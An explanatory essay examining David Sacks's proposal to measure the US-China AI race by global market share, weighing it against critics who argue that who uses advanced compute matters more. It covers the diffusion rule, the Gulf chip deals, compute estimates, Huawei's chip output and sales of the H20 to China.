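# Is global market share the right measure of the AI race? David Sacks's case for exporting AI chips and the objections to it

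## What did Sacks want to measure, and why?

In June 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that if American technology made up about 80% of the world's AI computing power in five years, the United States would have won the AI race with China. He used this measure to argue for looser exports of AI chips. Writers and guests at ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider's newsletter and podcast, replied that who uses the most powerful computing matters more than who sells it.

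### AI chips and export controls

An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models. Training is the costly stage in which a developer uses huge quantities of data to adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Both require repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times, so developers link thousands of chips in data centres. The resulting computing power, usually called compute, is roughly the number of chips times the performance of each.

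American firms, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, designs a competing line called Ascend. Chinese factories produce these chips with older machinery because the United States and some of its allies restrict sales of the best chipmaking tools to China.

Export controls give Washington a say over where American-designed chips go, even when a foreign factory makes them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the President regulate exports for national security and foreign policy reasons. This happens mainly through the Commerce Department, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods need a licence for which destinations, and how strictly officials should judge applications. An exporter can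 expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial" but has a chance of approval under case-by-case review. Controls on AI chips for China date from October 2022, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance under which exporters also need a licence to supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, wherever these operate.

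### The diffusion rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration extended chip licensing from selected destinations to the whole world. The new rule, called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion ("diffusion" means the spread of the technology), sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies and partners could buy freely. Existing restrictions stayed in place for countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. Most of America's trading partners fell in between, and the rule limited how many chips they could buy. The figures below are numbers of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, and come from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

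| Sale to the middle group | Limit |
|---|---|
| A small order | About 1,700 chips, with no licence and no effect on the country's cap |
| All unverified buyers in one country | 50,000 chips until 2027 |
| The same, if the government signs a security agreement with Washington | 100,000 chips |
| A local company with "national" verified status | 100,000 chips by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
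| A company from the top group with "universal" verified status | 7% of its worldwide AI compute in any one country, 25% in the whole group |

Holders of verified status had to meet security standards. American holders of "universal" verified status also had to keep at least half their compute in the United States. A separate clause required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights.

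The caps allowed plenty of chips for a university or a hospital but few for a country with its own AI ambitions. Steptoe calculated that the largest allowance, 320,000 chips, would draw at most about 0.2 gigawatts of power. At the time, Goldman Sachs expected AI data centres to add 68 gigawatts to world demand by 2027. The limits were meant to keep data centres in the middle group at least a year behind what the most advanced models needed.

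BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies the rule first on security grounds. It cites the intelligence agencies' assessment that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The rule was also meant to prevent diversion, the passing of exported chips to buyers who aren't allowed to have them, and to keep the training of the most advanced models at home. It had a commercial aim too, which sounds much like the one Sacks would put forward five months later. Biden's White House called it essential "that the world's AI runs on American rails". Both administrations wanted foreigners to use American technology, but Biden's officials would let them buy it in bulk only on conditions, and were willing to lose some sales as a result.

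The Japan Times (2025) reported "fierce industry opposition" when the rule came out. Critics argued, as Sacks later did, that Washington would push uncommitted countries towards China by treating them as suspects. The grouping also annoyed friendly governments, including those of Poland and Israel, which were placed in the middle group. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave three reasons: the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". On the same day, BIS warned industry about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and the possible consequences of letting American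 chips be used to train or run Chinese models.

The legal rescission has lagged behind the announcement. BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule, which had the same practical effect as rescinding it. But a regulation to repeal parts of the rule didn't go to the White House for review until February 2026, and BIS withdrew it in March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) on the blog Chemical Facility Security News. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations when the GAO examined it that May, the law firm Pillsbury noted.

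### Eighty per cent of what?

At Amazon's AWS Summit in Washington on 10 June 2025, Sacks said he wanted American technology to "become the standard" and that market share was the way to measure this, the news site MeriTalk reported. He said that if in five years "American technology is, say, 80 percent of global compute, that's winning".

He returned to the test in a Bloomberg Television interview on 6 October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025) reported that he described himself in the interview as "a China hawk". This time he spoke of the American technology stack, meaning chips, cloud services, models and applications. He said America would have won if its stack had 80% of the world market in five years, and lost if the Chinese stack, meaning Huawei chips and DeepSeek models, had 80%. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer that publishes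 its models' weights, so anyone can download and run them.

The June version counts only hardware, so an Nvidia chip adds to the American share wherever it is and whatever model it runs. The October version also counts models, and the two shares need not move together. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, 80 in American chips and 20 in Chinese ones. If half the American compute and all the Chinese compute is used to run Chinese models, America passes the June test with 80% of compute, but American models run on only 40%. Sacks offered no rule for combining the hardware and model shares into one figure.

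Sacks also did not say how he would judge a 60-40 split of the world market, or whether China's home market belongs in the total. Including China matters a great deal when the threshold is as high as 80%. If China made up a quarter of world demand and bought only Chinese products, the American share could not pass 75% even if every other country bought only American products.

Sriram Krishnan, who worked with Sacks as the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, came closer to naming something one could count. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025), he argued at a Politico conference on 16 September 2025 that winning came down to market share in chips and models. At another event that week he suggested tracking tokens, the pieces of text, each about a word or less, that a model reads and writes. Axios' *How the White House defines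 the AI race with China* called the idea "aspirational" because nobody has a good way to see how many tokens the Chinese stack handles.

Token counts measure use, while chip sales measure only capacity. But a token from a small model counts as much as one from a model that needs many times the compute, and the count doesn't show whose chips produced it. One source of partial figures is OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. In June 2026, Chinese models held several of the top places in its usage ranking, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The ranking covers only OpenRouter's customers and misses everybody who runs a downloaded model on their own machines.

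### Why market share?

Sacks's reasoning starts from Silicon Valley's experience with platforms. Companies want the most developers using their programming interfaces and the most apps in their app stores. More software attracts more users, who attract more developers, so an early lead tends to grow. Nvidia has this kind of advantage with CUDA, the software for programming its chips, which most AI developers have learned to use. Sacks wanted the whole American stack to grow in the same way, and he thought Washington's instincts were wrong for this. Under Biden, he said at the AWS Summit, diffusion had become "a dirty word", even though it "is how technology companies win".

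The comparison fits some layers better than others. An app store belongs to one company, and an app written for one kind of phone will not run on the other. The layers of the AI stack are easier to separate, since a developer can run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips and change models later without replacing hardware. Winning users at one layer therefore does not automatically win them at the next. The Trump administration has responded with a programme to promote American chips, models and applications abroad as a package.

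Sacks also said in October that a country which cannot buy the American stack will turn to the Chinese one. His example was the Gulf states, with which the administration had by then struck chip deals. He said Biden's policy had driven them "into China's arms", while Trump's kept China out of the region. On this view, when America refuses to sell, it loses a customer and the rival platform gains a user and developer. The argument depends on a Chinese supplier having enough good chips to spare, and Sacks assumed that Huawei was, or soon would be, such a supplier.

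Sacks's precedent was 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. He described a world in which the Chinese stack had 80% of the market and said that this was "what happened in 5G". That overstates Huawei's share. The company became the largest supplier of 5G equipment but never came near 80% of the world market. Washington spent years pressing allies to remove Huawei gear that was expensive to replace, which supports Sacks's point that infrastructure is hard to dislodge once a cheaper supplier has installed it. But Huawei's main rivals were Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, and the United States had no large maker of complete mobile networks. 5G is therefore weak evidence for the claim that American refusals send customers to China, because there was no comparable American product to refuse them.

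Sacks was more cautious about applying the argument to China. In June he said that America's most advanced chips should not go to its adversaries. In October he called exports to China a complicated question. He said the best chips would help China too much, but selling it nothing would speed up its efforts to do without American technology, so he saw a "compelling" case for selling it a weaker chip. Krishnan added that such sales take revenue from Huawei and so slow its progress. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued at the same Axios event that these sales defeat their own purpose, since even older American chips help Chinese companies improve their models. If Amodei is right, a sale to China raises the American share of chips but may lower the American share of models, and a measure that combines the two cannot show whether the sale was a good one.

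### One aim of three

Sacks wanted more than market share. At the AWS Summit he divided the race into three parts. American companies had to out-innovate their competitors, which to him meant that government should "let the private sector cook". The country had to build the most AI infrastructure. It also had to build the largest ecosystem of partners and users, and the 80% figure applied to this third part.

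Under infrastructure, he said that America needed "the most compute", and ideally "a large compute differential between the United States and China", which his critics at ChinaTalk would say mattered most. He thought this lead depended on domestic building permits and electricity, and warned that the American grid had hardly grown in a decade while China's had doubled. He did not discuss what should happen if the aim of a compute lead conflicted with the aim of market share. A chip that Nvidia ships to a foreign data centre raises the American share of global compute but adds nothing to the compute inside the United States, and when chips are scarce, an American developer may have wanted that chip. By October, when Sacks said he had "a very simple metric", he named only market share.

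Sacks left his White House post in March 2026. Reuters reported that he had reached the limit of his time as a special government employee and would now co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Trump had picked him to lead in December 2024. He kept defending the strategy in that role, though the threat he saw had changed. In June 2026 the administration made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, pointed out that this conflicted with a policy of exporting American AI. Sacks made a similar complaint on X. He wrote that Trump had been "exactly right" a year earlier to say that the way to win was to be "pro-innovation", and added, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril."

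Sacks explicitly mentioned exports again on 17 July, the day after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that beat the best American ones in blind tests of web-page coding. This time he was alarmed by a ranking of quality, which does not directly measure market share, but his remedy was the same. He told Axios for *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) that America would win if it kept to Trump's "pro-innovation, pro-infrastructure, pro-energy and pro-export vision".

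## Does it matter more who sells the chips or who uses them?

ChinaTalk published the main objection to Sacks's 80% test a month before he proposed it. In a May 2025 post, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the administration's new chip deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, and Schneider added comments. Market share in chips worried Mowshowitz only "in my role as Nvidia shareholder". He saw the race as a contest over who gets superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and so over who has the compute to build it.

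Mowshowitz argued that because the supply of advanced chips was limited, every chip sent to Abu Dhabi was one that a developer in America did not get. Nvidia and its American competitors could already sell every advanced chip the factories made, and big American technology companies had enough money to buy them all. He also thought the controls on China had shown how valuable compute is. DeepSeek had built an impressive model but said that a shortage of compute held it back, and Chinese companies were short of chips for inference too.

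According to *AI chips*, a data collection from the research institute Epoch AI, demand still exceeded supply in November 2026. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held, quarterly sales in 2029 would be about 40 times those of 2025, and a single shipment from 2025 would hardly matter. The objection is stronger against a standing policy of exporting a large part of each year's output. Even then, large foreign orders might persuade manufacturers to expand sooner, so each exported chip would eventually reduce American developers' supply by less than one chip.

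Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near can still accept much of the argument, because developers also need compute to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the other half for inference for its roughly one billion users. An American developer that runs short of chips will struggle to win the share of the model market that Sacks wanted.

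### An invented example

Suppose American firms make 100 units of compute, Chinese firms make 10, and all of it sells. American products then make up 100/110, or 91%, of world sales wherever the chips go, but the compute lead can vary a great deal depending on who buys them.

| Where the 100 American units go | American share of sales | Used by Americans | Used by Gulf firms | Used by Chinese firms | American lead over China |
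|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to American users | 91% | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| 30 to Gulf firms, 20 to China | 91% | 50 | 30 | 30 | 1.7 to 1 |
| America can power only 70, and 30 sit idle | 91% | 70 | 0 | 10 | 7 to 1 |
| America can power only 70, and 30 go to Gulf firms | 91% | 70 | 30 | 10 | 7 to 1 |
| The same, but Americans use 80% of the chips in the Gulf | 91% | 94 | 6 | 10 | 9.4 to 1 |

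In the second row, the sale to China accounts for most of the fall in the US lead. Selling only the 30 units to the Gulf would reduce the lead from 10:1 to 7:1. Selling only the 20 units to China would reduce it to 80 against 30, or 2.7:1, because those units would be subtracted from the US total and added to China's. The limited-supply argument is therefore stronger against selling to China than to the Gulf.

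The last three rows assume a shortage of electricity. American developers lose nothing when chips they could not have powered go to the Gulf, and they gain if they can use most of those chips over the internet. So whether they gain or lose from a Gulf deal depends on whether the chips could have run in America and on who uses them once they are in the Gulf.

### What the Gulf was promised and what it got

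When Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, beginning with a 1-gigawatt data centre. G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, would lead a consortium with American partners. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, calculated that 5 gigawatts could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, which made the campus bigger than any other major AI project announced by then. ChinaTalk cited a Bloomberg report that American companies would get 80% of the chips bound for the UAE and G42 the other 20%. In Saudi Arabia, state-owned Humain was to receive several hundred thousand Nvidia processors.

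Far fewer chips arrived. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the Commerce Department took until November 2025 to let Nvidia export 35,000 Blackwell processors to G42 and Humain, enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each company's home country. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year. By July 2026 it had received only a "first batch", whose size nobody has published. On 14 July the department moved the UAE into the same export category as America's traditional allies, so G42 can now buy the most advanced chips without such approval.

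By then licences were no longer the only obstacle. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that planners were replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, fortified sites, though Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still reported that the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned campus, were expected during 2026.

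The Trump administration sent contradictory signals the following month. On 20 November Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres in other countries, Daly and Cooper (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. He gave no details and said he had not yet told his own officials. Three days later, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a deal in *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), under which it will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Of these, 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar, the kind of project the President had just threatened to tax.

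### Schneider's objections

Schneider's first complaint in ChinaTalk was that the Gulf deals would "cannibalize US build-out". The deals have delivered too few chips to have displaced much American construction so far. The July rule and the Qatar deal make this worry more relevant for 2027 and 2028 than it was in the first year and a half.

He also feared that the deals would create new AI powers in countries he did not regard as real allies, when America could have had only China to contend with. The July rule lets G42 buy millions of chips and host the most advanced models, but the war has slowed construction, and the UAE depends on foreign specialists, who are harder to attract to a country under attack. Just Security also noted that most new deals in the region involved applying existing technology, such as banking tools, rather than training frontier models. A third AI power could emerge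 in the Gulf, but none had by late 2026.

Schneider's remaining complaint was that Washington could have asked for much more in return for the chips. This assumed that the Gulf would have had none without American ones, which depends on how many Huawei could have exported. He suggested charging three times the market rate and giving the premium to the Treasury, getting the Gulf to promise not to invest in Chinese technology firms, or at least giving American cloud companies an off-switch.

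Later events support him on this point. Just Security found no new security commitments from the UAE in return for the July rule, and no visible concessions on its relations with China. Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would "become a U.S. company, mostly owned by U.S. investors". That would give Washington more oversight of the company, but it had not yet happened when the United States lifted the restrictions.

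### Money and electricity

SemiAnalysis, a research firm led by Dylan Patel, gave the most detailed defence of the deals. According to ChinaTalk's summary, the firm saw the benefits as Gulf money, closer alignment of the region with American technology, and electricity. The firm also said the deals needed tight security, including protection for model weights.

Foreign investment answers the objection that chips are in limited supply only if American companies could not have paid for the chips without it. Mowshowitz doubted that they needed the money, since the largest technology companies were already investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year and could borrow cheaply. He was also sceptical of the sums on offer, because the UAE's promised $200 billion seemed to include aluminium, petroleum and aircraft, and its existing direct investment in the United States was only $38 billion.

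His point holds better for Google or Microsoft than for OpenAI, which owns very little of the hardware it uses and has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Gulf funds were discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for the company. So Gulf money may well help American developers buy compute. But a fund in Abu Dhabi can buy shares in OpenAI without receiving any chips, so the money justifies the exports only if the funds would not have invested without the exports.

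Closer alignment between a Gulf government and Washington may be worth having, but it doesn't answer the objection, because American developers still have fewer chips. Mowshowitz also questioned whether buying American hardware ties a customer to the rest of the American stack.

The strongest defence of the Gulf deals is that America may not have had the electricity to run the chips itself. Tyler Cowen, an economist, argued that the Gulf states had plenty of energy, while local opposition in the United States would prevent building "at the required speeds". Refusing the deals could therefore mean that China reached superintelligence first. He supposed that he would make the deals if he were president, though he had "very little confidence" in anyone's judgement, including his own. He also asked who would really control the data centres and who could shut them down.

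Mowshowitz agreed that power was the valuable part of the deal but thought America was short of it by choice. Five gigawatts is about 1% of average American electricity use, and he saw no sign that the government had made an all-out effort to supply it. By contrast, at full capacity the campus could use power equal to as much as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

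The Gulf's advantage in speed was also smaller than Cowen's argument suggests. Just Security cites a model in which the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data centre before the war, against about two years in the United States. A wartime delay of six months would more than cancel that lead. When the model also includes war insurance and somewhat higher building costs, a data centre in the UAE earns a lower return than one in the United States.

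But Cowen was right about local opposition. Daly and Cooper described data centres as "politically toxic" in the United States by November 2026, when the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines. Some companies are building their own power supply instead of waiting for the grid. Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that SpaceXAI was building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring its chips fully online, with six times the capacity of the campus's first 200 megawatts. The power shortage is real, but it does not show that the next chip has to go abroad.

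Mowshowitz would have accepted a deal with the Gulf states if five conditions were all met. America had to keep control of the chips and what they were used for, be able to count on the Gulf states to remain friends, and have no better terms available. The friendships had to be worth more than he thought they were. The deal also had to change how many chips America or China could put to work, either because money or electricity would otherwise have run out or because China had spare chips and nowhere to run them. The July 2026 rule made the first condition harder to meet, since the security requirements on earlier shipments were attached to licences that the UAE no longer needs.

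### Sacks's replies

Sacks, who had negotiated the deals alongside Krishnan, wrote in May 2025 that he was "genuinely perplexed" that any self-proclaimed China hawk could oppose them. He said the only question to ask was "does China wish it had made these deals?" He answered "Yes of course it does" and said Trump had made them first.

China would no doubt have liked the Gulf's money and friendship, though it may not have had enough chips to offer in return. Even if it did, Sacks's question only invites a comparison between the American deal and a Chinese one. The critics were comparing the deal with keeping the chips at home or selling them on stricter terms. China could have wanted the same deal even if it left American developers with less compute than they might otherwise have had.

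On 17 May Sacks questioned his critics' motives, writing that effective altruists had needed to "rebrand" after Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud and were now posing as China hawks, with the same aim of slowing technology down. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about dangerous AI, and Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of its largest donors. Some critics of the deals did have such worries. Mowshowitz, for example, wanted AI regulated, but he argued from Sacks's own premise that all that mattered was beating China. Others objected for reasons unrelated to slowing AI. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asked why America would want to "offshore the infrastructure" of a key technology.

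Sacks could have replied better by citing the reported 80/20 split. If American companies use four-fifths of the chips in the UAE, they lose at most a fifth of what the objection supposes, and nothing if the remaining chips would have sat idle in the United States. Krishnan came closer to this argument when he wrote that the partnerships would help American companies expand in the region while also adding compute in the United States. But the split had only been reported in the press, and the administration had not published the fine print that Sacks was urging people to read.

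### What should a rival measure count?

Critics who reject sales as the measure need another one. In October 2025, Schneider interviewed Chris McGuire, a former official at the State Department and the National Security Council, for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Schneider asked whether a measure of national power should include only the chips inside the United States, or only those belonging to American "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest fleets of data centres. McGuire called it a fair question but did not choose either measure. He said that America was at "well over 50% of global compute", and that China would have to satisfy its own huge market before it could compete abroad.

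Epoch AI has since published estimates of where AI compute is located, who owns it and who uses it. Its *Geopolitics of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which make up about a third of China's compute by Epoch's median estimate. Including them would raise the Chinese share to roughly 8%. The share also depends on the unit used. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts gigawatts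 of power and gets about 11% for China from the same ownership data, most likely because the chips in China do less work per watt.

The figures for use are the least complete. Epoch's median estimates for December 2025 are that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Epoch gives no matching estimates for Chinese developers. Its ownership figures imply that all Chinese companies together held a little over a million, not counting smuggled chips, so OpenAI alone probably used more. But Chinese developers also rent chips in other countries, and neither Epoch's ownership figures for China nor its smuggling estimates include those chips.

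The same chip can be credited to different countries depending on whether chips are counted by location, ownership or use. In October 2026 Humain announced 84 megawatts of new Nvidia computing capacity, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If Humain owns the chips serving that customer and runs them in Saudi Arabia, they are Saudi by location and ownership but American by use. Similarly, a chip in Virginia that an American cloud company owns and rents to a Chinese developer is Chinese only by use. If G42 does become an American company, the American share by ownership will rise even if no chips move or change users.

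Counting chips by who uses them fits the limited-supply objection best, because developers train and run models on whatever compute they can get, whoever owns it. Use is also the hardest of the three to observe and the quickest to change, since a rental contract can end and a host government can cut the power. The chips' location shows some of that risk. Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain count as American by ownership, but Just Security reported in July 2026 that their servers had been offline since early March.

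## Would Huawei have won the customers America turned away?

Sacks's warning that customers America turns away will go to China holds only if Huawei has good chips to spare. Commenting on the Gulf deals in May 2025, Schneider wrote that the Gulf's real alternative to American chips was no chips at all, because Huawei could not have supplied any.

Estimates from the time support him. The Commerce Department said Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. McGuire, the former official Schneider interviewed that October, thought an Nvidia chip was five or six times as good as a Huawei one. On those figures, Huawei would have needed at least 175,000 Ascends, nearly its whole output for the year, to match the 35,000 Blackwells that Washington approved for the Gulf in November 2025. It would have needed more than 12 million to match the 2.5 million B200s that the full Abu Dhabi campus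 could hold.

Huawei could, however, always find a few hundred chips for a small customer's showcase project. Schneider complained on ChinaTalk that about 100 chips in Malaysia had been enough for White House officials to post that China was expanding abroad. But export controls are a poor explanation for orders that small, because even the diffusion rule would have let such a buyer order American chips without a licence.

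### McGuire's calculation

McGuire argued that Huawei was behind in both the number of chips and the quality of each, and that the two gaps multiply. He used two estimates of Huawei's 2025 output. The Commerce Department's figure was 200,000 Ascend chips, while a Bloomberg report that Huawei would double its output to 600,000 in 2026 implied 300,000. Nvidia was making about 5 million chips a year. The table multiplies his inputs, all estimates from October 2025, and keeps Nvidia's output at 5 million for both years.

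| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips | 200,000 to 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Nvidia's chips | 5 million | 5 million |
| Work done by one Nvidia chip, in Huawei chips | 5 to 6 | perhaps 10 |
| Nvidia's total compute, as a multiple of Huawei's | 83 to 150 | 83 |

McGuire himself put the gap at about 50 to 1, which matches the ratio for 600,000 Ascends if an Nvidia chip stayed six times as good. He expected the gap in quality to widen. Using the two companies' published plans, he calculated that Nvidia's best chip in late 2027 would have 26 times the performance of Huawei's best. Huawei would have to make about 200 million chips to match Nvidia's total output that year. He estimated that this would take 11 million wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips, even if a generous proportion of the chips worked. TSMC processes about 17 million wafers a year for all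 its customers.

Some of McGuire's assumptions favoured Huawei, such as that it could link any number of chips without losing performance. But matching Nvidia is much harder than winning a foreign customer, which requires only that Huawei make more chips than China wants to keep. McGuire thought Huawei would not have chips to spare, because China's demand was growing faster than its factories could expand.

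Huawei has since made more chips than he assumed. It shipped 572,000 in China in the first half of 2026 alone, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). If it ships as many in the second half, the 2026 gap in the table falls from 83 to about 44. This comparison is loose because Huawei's 910C is two older processors packaged together, which may be counted as one chip in one source and two in another. Nvidia has grown too. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. If much of that growth came from more and better chips, the gap is wider than 44.

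McGuire read Huawei's plans to mean that it would not have a chip as good as Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, until the end of 2027. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported in September that Huawei's next model, the Ascend 960, would go on sale in 2027 and that the company still trailed Nvidia's top chips. It described Huawei as exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, which is far less than equipping a Gulf state.

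Prices inside China also suggest that Huawei has few chips to spare. By the end of October 2026, sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Beijing could still send Ascends abroad for diplomatic reasons, but that would leave Chinese companies short of chips.

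### Nvidia's falling share in China

America has refused more customers in China than in any other market, so China should be the best place to test Sacks's claim. IDC's figures seem at first to support him. Nvidia's share of the AI chips shipped in China fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%.

But Nvidia's share can fall without Huawei gaining any customers. Suppose Nvidia sells 90 chips in a country and Huawei sells 10. If Washington blocks 60 of Nvidia's chips and Huawei still sells 10, Nvidia's share drops from 90% to 75% and Huawei's rises from 10% to 25%, even though Huawei has replaced none of the blocked chips and the country gets 60 fewer.

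In China, Huawei replaced only part of what Nvidia lost. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, about 530,000 (44%) fewer than a year earlier. Huawei had shipped more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025, so it gained fewer than 272,000, or about half of Nvidia's loss. Smaller Chinese suppliers made up some of the difference. Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, had 7% of the market and Cambricon had 5%, and nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more than they had a year before.

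Nvidia and Huawei together shipped at least 260,000 fewer chips than in the first half of 2025. All other suppliers shipped about 750,000, so the whole market shrank unless their combined sales grew by more than half.

Other counts put China's chipmakers further ahead. Eric Xu of Huawei said in September 2026 that the company's Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, though Huawei conceded that data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) put Chinese suppliers' combined share of their home market at more than half, which is compatible with IDC's figures. As the title suggests, Chinese developers still relied on Nvidia to train their most advanced models.

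McGuire gave a reason to doubt the American industry's warnings about Huawei. Once Washington began to allow sales of chips only slightly better than China's best, Nvidia had a motive to exaggerate how good Chinese chips were. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind", which McGuire called "patently false".

### Sacks's case for selling China older chips

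Sacks favored selling China only older chips because a Chinese company that buys an Nvidia chip may not buy one of Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei would then lose money it could have spent on its next design, and a customer whose engineers would have found faults in its chips and written software for them. Nvidia could spend that money on its own research, and American developers would keep their lead because they use newer chips.

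McGuire objected that Beijing can reserve as much of the market as Chinese factories can supply and let companies buy Nvidia chips as well. Huawei would then sell everything it makes whether or not Nvidia is allowed in, and the American chips would add to China's compute.

Sacks's arguments about China and the Gulf both depend on Huawei having chips to spare. If Huawei cannot make enough for China, it has none to sell to the customers America refuses, and it loses few sales when Nvidia enters the Chinese market. Prices in China suggest that Huawei had no surplus in late 2026.

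Sacks could reply that factories take years to build, and that Chinese investors would build fewer if they expected Nvidia to compete for the sales. That would matter in an open market, but much less if investors expect Beijing to guarantee Huawei's sales.

### The H20

The strategy's first test was the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within American limits on sales to China. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025).

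How far the H20 lagged behind the H100 depends on what the buyer wants it for. Training takes a lot of arithmetic, and the H20 can do only about 15% as much per second as the H100. But when a model answers a user, the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory again for every token, and it does fairly little arithmetic with them. Speed then depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can fetch data. The H20 can fetch about 4 terabytes a second, compared with about 3.35 for the H100.

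An H20 takes about 17 milliseconds to fetch all the weights of a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, and an H100 takes about 21. The arithmetic for one token takes the H20 only about one millisecond, so it serves a single user about a fifth faster than the H100, even though its arithmetic is slower. Companies usually serve many users at once and can use each fetch of the weights for all of them. With a few dozen requests running together, the H20's slow arithmetic begins to limit its speed. The H20 was still useful for inference, which is why McGuire agreed with those who wanted to control it.

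The H20 was the main AI chip that Nvidia could legally sell in China in early 2025. On paper, Huawei's 910C does several times as much arithmetic as an H20, and nearly as much as an H100. McGuire thought the 910C performed quite a bit worse in practice, but Huawei may still have replaced more of the lost training capacity than the number of chips suggests.

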